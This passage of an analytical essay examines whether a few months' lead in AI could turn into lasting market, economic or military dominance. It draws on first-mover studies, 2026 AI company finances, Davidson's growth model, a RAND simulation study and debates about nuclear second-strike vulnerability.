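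Scarce assets and scale probably help the leaders more. Lieberman thinks buying up resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice, but AI may be an exception while advanced chips and electricity are in short supply. A developer with many customers can also spread the cost of training a model over more sales. However, every answer the model gives uses computing power, so the developer's costs rise more with use than those of ordinary software.

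### How often pioneers stay in front

Early studies found that pioneers, the first companies to enter a market, did very well, with average market shares of about 30 per cent. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) argued that the data were biased because the two main databases left out failed companies and relied on people inside each company to say when it had entered the market. In one database, 52 per cent of businesses called themselves pioneers.

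Golder and Tellis instead used 450 articles and 125 books, many written when the products were new, to identify the first company to sell each of 36 products, from safety razors to personal computers. Their sample favoured pioneers, since 12 of the products came from a list of unusually stable brands and seven had famous pioneers. They also tracked "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

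| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products launched since the Second World War. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to committing a lot of money at the right time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. Even so, the median pioneer among the postwar products led for only five years.

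Golder and Tellis found that 67 per cent of durable-goods pioneers failed, compared with 28 per cent of other pioneers, and they attribute the difference to faster technological change. That is a bad sign for AI developers. But the study measured market share, and a pioneer could make large profits before it failed.

Later research on profits was also mostly unfavorable to pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that being first reduced long-term profits on average. A 2016 study found that Europe's pioneers of second-generation mobile networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI developers release new models every few months, so their customers have far more opportunities to reconsider their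 provider than mobile customers did. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks being first helps in some circumstances.

Even successful innovators keep little of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. This figure is an average across the economy, so it is a weak guide to what one AI company would keep. If AI were worth $5 trillion a year to the world, even 2.2 per cent would be $110 billion a year.

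### The first change of leader

OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT in November 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, by $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion.

The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. The journalist 赵 explains in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* that Anthropic counts everything customers spend on its models through cloud companies and records the cloud companies' share as a cost, whereas OpenAI leaves that share out. Anthropic's new position also may not last. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September. That is nearly double its pace in the second quarter, though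 investors had hoped for almost $70 billion.

### Falling prices

The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A newer ability can become cheap even sooner. Epoch AI found that four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled it at about a thirtieth of the cost.

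Open-weight models push prices down particularly hard. Any company with suitable chips can offer the same model, so the companies that run it compete mainly on price. Economists use the term *commoditisation* for products becoming so alike that customers buy the cheapest. The developer of a closed model can charge extra only for what the open models can't yet do.

There were signs of this in the autumn of 2026. 赵 reports that the price of Anthropic's tokens had reached a record low by October. According to data he cites from the payments company Ramp, businesses' use of AI kept growing quickly while their spending on it was flat at best, because open models had gained market share.

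### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026, which it published before a planned sale of shares, are less gloomy than that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, but its customers as a group were still spending more.

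Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same amount of use, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so price competition reduced growth by only about a tenth.

Costs were a bigger problem. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). In dollars, they rose from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, an increase equal to roughly 80 per cent of the growth in revenue.

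Some of this may be temporary. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it says cost much more than long-term ones, and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge and employees' pay in shares, its operating margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent. This is a decent margin, but far below what a company with a secure monopoly might earn.

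To get cheaper computing, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. These contracts may keep scarce capacity away from rivals, which is the second of Lieberman and Montgomery's advantages. But Anthropic will still owe most of the money if a rival takes its customers. An earlier version of the filing listed commitments of at least $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which the company could not cancel.

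### Whether customers would stay

A lead of a few months could still be valuable for years if it brings in customers who then find it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that this is happening with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PitchBook puts its share of the market for coding tools among large businesses at 54 per cent. These customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, but it expects switching to remain difficult.

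Other evidence suggests that Anthropic can't count on this yet. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic still has to become almost impossible to replace. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". The same report says that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to Ramp. This would have been unlikely if OpenAI's head start had locked in business customers, though many of Anthropic's customers may have been new to AI or may have kept paying for both.

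Customers switch quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and within 12 months accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens there. Meituan, a food-delivery company, reached the top three within a month of entering. But OpenRouter attracts the developers who most want to switch between models, and a cheap model can process many tokens while earning little. A bank that has spent a year connecting Claude to its records would probably switch more slowly.

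### The case for a few winners

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. A frontier model is very expensive to develop, but its developer can then sell it for a huge range of uses. The results of Nordhaus, and of Golder and Tellis, suggest instead that competition will pass most of the gains to customers. But they studied earlier technologies, few of which needed anything like $895 billion of spending from one company.

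By late 2026, frontier AI development in the United States was already largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul. If the cost of competing keeps rising, one of the three might eventually drop out, and new companies would find it harder to enter.

Anthropic's growth is also evidence against full commoditisation. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, although open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026 and usually cost much less. Some customers were paying for reliability, support or familiar tools, but many evidently thought a model a few months ahead was worth the higher price.

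Yet the first company need not dominate a concentrated market. Three companies with similar models can still undercut one another, as Anthropic's price cuts suggest, and a natural monopoly could go to whichever of them raised the most money. Dozens of Chinese companies also make models. Even if none reaches the frontier, they limit what the leaders can charge for abilities more than several months old.

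### Keeping the best model in-house

A company with a large enough lead could stop selling its best model and use it to compete with its own customers. It would write software, find drugs and make trades itself, and collect the profits that software companies, drug companies and investment funds would otherwise have made. Developers already do a milder version of this. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code in competition with coding tools that other companies have built on Claude. Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to stop a monopoly in AI models from spreading into the industries that use them.

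How much a developer gains by withholding a model from sale depends on how much better the model is than the best one its competitors can buy. Suppose the companies in one industry spend $100 billion a year on work that AI can help with. The best model on sale cuts that to $80 billion, and the withheld model would cut it to $70 billion. The developer's advantage is $10 billion a year, because its competitors can still buy the other model. If a rival starts selling an equally good model after eight months, the developer can gain at most about $7 billion, even if it takes over the whole industry on the first day.

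In practice it would take over much more slowly. A new drug needs clinical trials, a bank needs a licence, and most businesses need customers who trust them. Established companies already have these things, which is one reason Lieberman thinks they often do well as fast followers. Eight months might be long enough to make money in financial markets or to release a competing piece of software, but not to build a new drug company. A developer could enter many industries at once if its AI could run businesses with few people, though it would need computing power for all of them.

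A developer that owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing could hardly stop selling AI altogether, so it would more plausibly keep its best model for itself and sell its second-best. This would work only while the second-best model could compete with rivals' products, which requires a lead of at least one generation. Leads that large have rarely lasted among the top American companies.

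### What a lead of a few months is worth

At present, a lead of a few months lets a company charge more for the newest abilities and gives it a chance to win customers. The value of those customers depends mostly on how long they stay. Suppose a lead wins contracts that bring in $10 billion in their first year, at a profit margin of 15 per cent. If half of the remaining business leaves each year, the contracts will bring in $20 billion in total and earn $3 billion in profit. If only a tenth leaves each year, they will bring in $100 billion and earn $15 billion. Either profit would be large for a company without amounting to control of a market.

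A longer lead would make being first more valuable. If automated research kept rivals two years behind instead of a few months, the leader could charge high prices for much longer, and withholding its best model would make more sense. Even then, cheaper models would limit its profits wherever customers didn't need the best. A two-year-old model may be good enough for writing routine emails, for example. But customers would keep paying for the leader's model to trade shares or defend a network against hackers who use AI, because being slightly worse than an opponent in these areas can lead to large losses.

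Customers might also find it harder to switch developers. An AI agent that had worked inside a company for three years could know its records, staff and unwritten rules as well as a long-serving manager. If the company couldn't transfer that knowledge to another developer's agent, it might not switch even to a better and cheaper one. But a capable enough rival agent might learn the same things in a week, or move the data and rewrite the software itself. More capable AI could therefore make switching harder or easier, and which one happens may depend on whether customers insist on keeping their agents' records in a form that other developers' agents can use.

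## Whether a lead could grow into economic dominance

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI might dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. He calls his conclusions tentative, and most of the essay discusses objections to them.

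### Growth that keeps speeding up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern if it does physical work as well as mental work. A country could then use its output to build chips and robots, whose labour would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

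He illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1:

| kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
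|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.495 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 | 99% |

When kt reaches 0.5, the leader's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the process earlier.

The follower stays the same length of time behind the leader, as Kokotajlo's two cars stay three seconds apart. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, it is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. This requires the follower to remain 14 years behind. If it were only eight months behind, about as far as Chinese AI developers have recently been, both economies would have to double every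 five weeks to produce the same ratio. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible, but only near the limits of technology.

### Trade and the need for half the world economy

The equation treats each economy as self-contained. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, their bloc would have three quarters of world output and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

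Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output also grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72 per cent of the world economy. The same increase would give China two thirds.

This comparison is generous, because Britain's eightfold rise took four centuries and began long before the Industrial Revolution. Historical estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870. A similar threefold rise would give the United States barely half. By 1950, Britain's share had fallen to between 6 and 7 per cent as other countries industrialised.

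The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the paper is mainly about the divide between developing countries and rich countries that can afford to invest in AI. That is closer to what happened in the nineteenth century, when a group of countries pulled ahead together. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan produced about 28 per cent of world output in 1820 and 60 per cent in 1950, but only 44 per cent in 2008. A group can therefore come to produce more than half of world output and later fall below half, at least when its growth doesn't keep speeding up.

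A bloc could also start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half. Without Australia, the bloc would lose its majority, although his list leaves out South Korea and Taiwan. If output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, as in the historical estimates above, the bloc probably produces less than half.

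Even a bloc that starts with a small majority of world output might not come to dominate the world economy. By Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 51 per cent becomes twice as large as the rest of the world only after the world economy has grown almost 19-fold. If growth reached its limits before then, the bloc would be larger than the rest but far short of 99 per cent of world output.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

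No country makes everything it needs to grow. Only the Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third. Relative sizes would stay the same, so a leader with more than half of world output could still outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually or use its strong position to negotiate better terms. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

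But the two sides might not lose the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the rest have 40 per cent. If the end of trade cuts the leader's output to a third of its previous level and everyone else's to a half, the leader's share falls to 50 per cent and it no longer has a majority. So the country with the best AI must also depend on imports no more than its rivals do.

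In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson says that suppliers could also demand a large share of the gains. If one AI developer were six months ahead, ASML could wait and work with the second-best developer instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, or pay its suppliers so much that they helped the leader build its own machines. Davidson thought this would still take many months, because ASML built up its equipment over years and keeps some of its knowledge offline or in its employees' heads. A lead of a few months could run out before the leader had replaced this one supplier.

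### Copying between economies

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. Followers could do the same after AGI, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI is worth more to a company that can combine it with them. American AI might direct workers in Germany to build robots with German machines. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany, where the government could tax the output. If several American AI companies competed for the work, German factory owners might also keep most of the profit.

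Kokotajlo compares this to the mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India. He argues that the factories may well be on foreign soil, but whoever has the best technology will still get most of the gains. He also repeats his argument that people wouldn't copy faster just because technology advanced faster, so a new product would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had worked out how it was made.

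Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had similar AI, but doubted that followers would get it in time. Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He accepted that a follower that far behind might copy too slowly, though he expected it to get equally good AI once software stopped improving so quickly.

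The outcome depends heavily on how much the leader can build before followers get similar AI. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of the world economy and has a six-month lead, during which nobody else grows at all. Its share would rise to 32 per cent if its factories and robots doubled once a year, and to about 96 per cent if they doubled every month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the United States far short of a majority. Kokotajlo expects much faster growth, and gives more than a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could get from research to working nanotechnology in under three months.

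A government could give the leader more time by restricting what its companies sell abroad. This would make the country poorer in the short run, though its share of world output might rise. AI companies would resist losing foreign customers, especially if Chinese companies could take them. Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to cutting off other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend today's controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might restrict trade even more tightly.

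### Whether the winning bloc would stay together

If 51 per cent of the world can outgrow the other 49 per cent, part of the winning group can then outgrow the rest of that group. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. First, 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 break away and outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, because they could be the next to lose.

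Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away. One commenter doubted that a government could do this. If a few people owned the AI and most of the wealth, the commenter argued, the rest of the population might be too poor to keep control of the government, and the owners would have little reason to keep sharing with their fellow citizens.

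### Resources in space

Davidson's other argument is that a country could use a temporary lead in technology to be the first to capture resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined.

If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 per cent of world output would take 60 per cent of the resources, and its share of output wouldn't change. But the claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reaches 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. When technology stops improving, other countries catch up and the American share falls. If the United States has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, though, it keeps most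 of its advantage even after everyone has the same technology.

If the first country to arrive in space could take nearly everything there, a country with 60 per cent could gain much more than that. Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it, and he sets aside military intervention. The argument about space therefore adds little to the case that a small lead would grow, but it is a good reason to think a very large lead might last.

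He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would be enough.

### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country, so it could avoid sales that helped its rivals. But it would first need to monopolize the best AI, then acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined.

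The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If a company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. With a doubling time of one year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion.

After discussing the question with other researchers, Davidson decided he had underestimated the company's chances. He now thinks the count should start later, when AI has already improved itself a great deal and could design much better robots. In his most plausible version, the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that initially double every month. Six monthly doublings would produce only $16 trillion, so the doubling time would have to keep shrinking. Davidson would still bet against the company, even without considering whether a government would let it try.

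### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's equation has one feedback loop, from output to more output. Sytsma's RAND study models several loops at once. It follows three gaps between a leading economy and a following one: T is the gap in the quality of AI technology, D is the gap in how widely the two economies deploy AI, and H is the gap in hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

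dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

(λ and β have different meanings here from those in the growth equation for AI research.)

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap closes as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, better technology helps the leader widen its technological lead, as in recursive self-improvement. The other two λs are always negative.

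The remaining terms connect the gaps:

- β is how much the leader's technology improves as it learns from using AI widely. The term min(D, H) means that the leader can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run.
- ρ is how much better technology increases the use of AI.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment.
- μ is how much the income gap, Y, adds to the growth of the hardware gap.

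If investment responds quickly, Y equals T + D, or T + H when hardware is scarce. The income gap takes longer to open if investment responds slowly.

### How a lead can grow without recursive self-improvement

Even if λ₁ is negative, a lead can feed on itself. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The lead grows if the loop between better AI and wider use is stronger than the forces that close the gaps, which means βρ must be greater than λ₁λ₂. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is about 0.02 and the gaps close. If both are 0.25, their product is about 0.06 and the gaps grow, although the gaps measured in logarithms eventually grow by only about 5 per cent a year.

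When hardware is short, wider use has to wait for more chips and data centres. The lead then grows if the leader earns enough from AI to keep buying hardware faster than the follower catches up:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

At the midpoints of Sytsma's ranges for these parameters, counting only negative values of λ₁, the left side is about 0.026 and the right side about 0.028, so the gap closes, but only just. To keep the gap from closing, the leader would have to raise μ to a level that Sytsma equates with spending a little over 5 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, or well over $1 trillion a year for the United States. By comparison, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of world output. This route to dominance would probably require investment on a scale usually seen only in wartime, though it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

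### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with fast and slow investment:

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
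|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead grew but did not reach a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. Sytsma counts such a lead as a decisive economic advantage because it is self-reinforcing, but few people would call it dominance.

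Technology reinforced itself in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Another 80 runs reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it purely through the loop between wider use and better technology, because hardware usually ran short as deployment grew.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead disappeared. This is largely because, in the model's equations, doubling every gap once the head start has faded also doubles all later gaps, so a larger lead can't turn a closing gap into a growing one. Sytsma notes that catch-up might instead get stronger as the gap widens, in which case a runaway lead could level off at a very large but finite size.

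The head starts also have larger economic effects than their lengths suggest. With fast investment, an average 24-month head start makes the leader about seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback, and an average three-month one makes it about 28 per cent richer. No company's or country's lead in AI has yet had an economic effect as large as that of the longer head starts.

### How much depends on the assumptions

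Most of the divergence in the simulations comes from the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so the percentages in the table are not estimates of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5 per cent of the draws positive. In those runs, technology reinforced itself from the start, and under the equations the lead then always keeps growing.

About 2,500 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, meaning that technology reinforces itself. Of these, 1,942 (roughly 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 per cent) of the other 1,500 or so. Weighting the two groups by a 20 per cent chance that technology will reinforce itself would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent, compared with 51 per cent across all the runs.

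The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up AI research. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others copy its advances. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.2.

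Each run also keeps its parameters constant for 20 years. If the leader's technology starts 10 per cent better than the follower's and λ₁ is 0.25, halfway between zero and the upper limit, then with no other feedback it would be more than a million times as good after 20 years. Sytsma doesn't offer the model as a precise forecast, and limits on software, energy or materials would probably stop such growth much earlier. A shorter period of self-reinforcement could still produce a large gap, but the follower might catch up once that period ended.

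The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and be up to 16 times as productive. An appendix relaxes the first assumption. If AI labour amounts to nine times human labour and the two are perfect substitutes, 10 per cent more AI adds about 9 per cent to effective labour. If they are less close substitutes (an elasticity of 2), it adds about 7.5 per cent. A lead in deployment then adds less to income, though the gap can still grow. The appendix doesn't cover economies in which only people can do some essential work. In such an economy, a shortage of workers could hold back the leader however much AI it had.

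The model also has no explicit trade. The German factories in Davidson's example would affect it only by making λ₁ or λ₂ more negative, so the simulations can't show how much trade would spread the leader's technology. Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. If it didn't, a fast-growing economy might not give the leading country any power.

### How early a follower would have to act

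Sytsma also took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies a follower could adopt when the leader's income was five times its own. In the first, which he calls *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, and makes it harder for the leader to learn from deployment and reinvest its income. In the second, *ecosystem containment*, the follower limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

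These are the shares of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

| Policy | Strength | Technology reinforces itself | Technology does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. When technology reinforced itself, strong denial worked in about a quarter of runs if the follower acted at the earliest point Sytsma tested. He concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength.

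Waiting for a fivefold gap would leave a follower little time to respond. Suppose the logarithm of the income ratio grows by 25 per cent a year. A leader that starts 10 per cent richer would take about 11 years to become five times as rich, but only another four to become 100 times as rich. For most of the first decade, the gap would be modest, like many that have closed before.

However, the poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ can be as high as 0.50 in these runs. About 12 per cent of the positive values are below 0.06, which is close to the share of runs in which the policy worked. A follower that could do more damage to the leader's research would have better odds, even if it acted late.

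The follower would also need the means to carry out these policies. It can deny the leader chips only if it controls something the leader needs to make or buy them. Since the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, China would have to find other supplies to withhold. The best time to withhold them would be before it could tell whether the American lead would grow or fade.

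## Whether an AI lead could become military dominance

In Sytsma's simulations, an economic lead took about a decade to become overwhelming. Some people expect better AI to bring military dominance much sooner. For that to happen, the leader's AI would have to design better weapons or ways of fighting. Factories would then have to build the weapons, and the armed forces would have to learn to use them. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would also have to destroy or block almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

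### From a design to a working force

AI would probably speed up design the most, but design is often a small part of the work. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but it took 11 more months of testing and manufacturing before American regulators authorised it. Weapons can take far longer. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Small drones are much quicker to make. Ukraine had almost no mass production of them when Russia invaded in 2022, but it built about two million in 2024.

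Past programmes like these suggest very rough times for three kinds of weapon, if factories keep working at about today's speed:

| | Cyberattack | Millions of small drones | National missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Days to months | Weeks to months | Years |
| Production | Almost none | One to two years | Many years |
| Deployment | Days to months | Months | Years |
| Main physical needs | Computing power and a way into the target | Motors, batteries, chips, explosives | Interceptors, radars, satellites, launch sites |

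A lead of eight months would be long enough to mount a cyberattack but not to build a missile shield, unless AI also made factories much faster.

James Fearon argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025) that even if AI had brilliant ideas for drone swarms, people would still have to set up production and make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive, and that this depends more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

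### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. The Iraqi army was about as large as the coalition's. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantages came from fairly ordinary technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night. Aschenbrenner concludes that a leader wouldn't need "godlike" technology to win just as easily. He expects billions of AI researchers to design new weapons, which robot factories would build.

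Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons can be decisive, but the coalition's weapons were already in service, with trained crews. A country with better AI would at first have only better weapon designs. Even with its weapons in service, the coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces, and it bombed Iraq for 38 days before the ground war began.

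The military with the AI lead might face a well-prepared opponent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AI would widen the gap between the best militaries and those unready for modern war. But he expects smaller gains against another advanced military, which would spread out and hide its forces and give up ground to gain time.

Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that was losing as badly as Iraq could threaten the other side's cities.

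### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to retaliate after an attack. This retaliation is known as a *second strike*. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that during the Cold War, either superpower could expect the other to destroy it if it attacked first. Countries protect their ability to retaliate by putting missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving.

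Aschenbrenner thinks AI could find a rival's submarines and missile launchers. A submarine makes a little noise, disturbs the water and slightly alters the magnetic field around it. These signals are faint, but AI might locate the submarine by combining readings from seabed microphones, satellites and underwater drones. It could search for launchers by combining satellite images with intercepted communications. Aschenbrenner also imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces.

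The attacker has to find the weapons and also destroy them all at almost the same moment, along with any bombers and hidden stores. If it has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it destroys all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.99 per cent chance against each. Real failures would often happen together, since one flaw in a sensor network could leave dozens of launchers intact. A single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

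Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success, because it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and the attacker could never rehearse it. This objection is weaker for the search for submarines than for the strike itself, because a country could test its sensors on its own submarines, or follow a rival's for months and check the predictions.

The rival could also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon suggests using decoys or hiding weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships.

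Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough for a successful first strike, because the problem is mathematically intractable. However, AI can often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in general, as it does in chess. Geist's argument is more convincing here than it would be for most military problems, because an attacker could still lose several cities if its first strike were only approximately successful.

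### Stopping the missiles that survive

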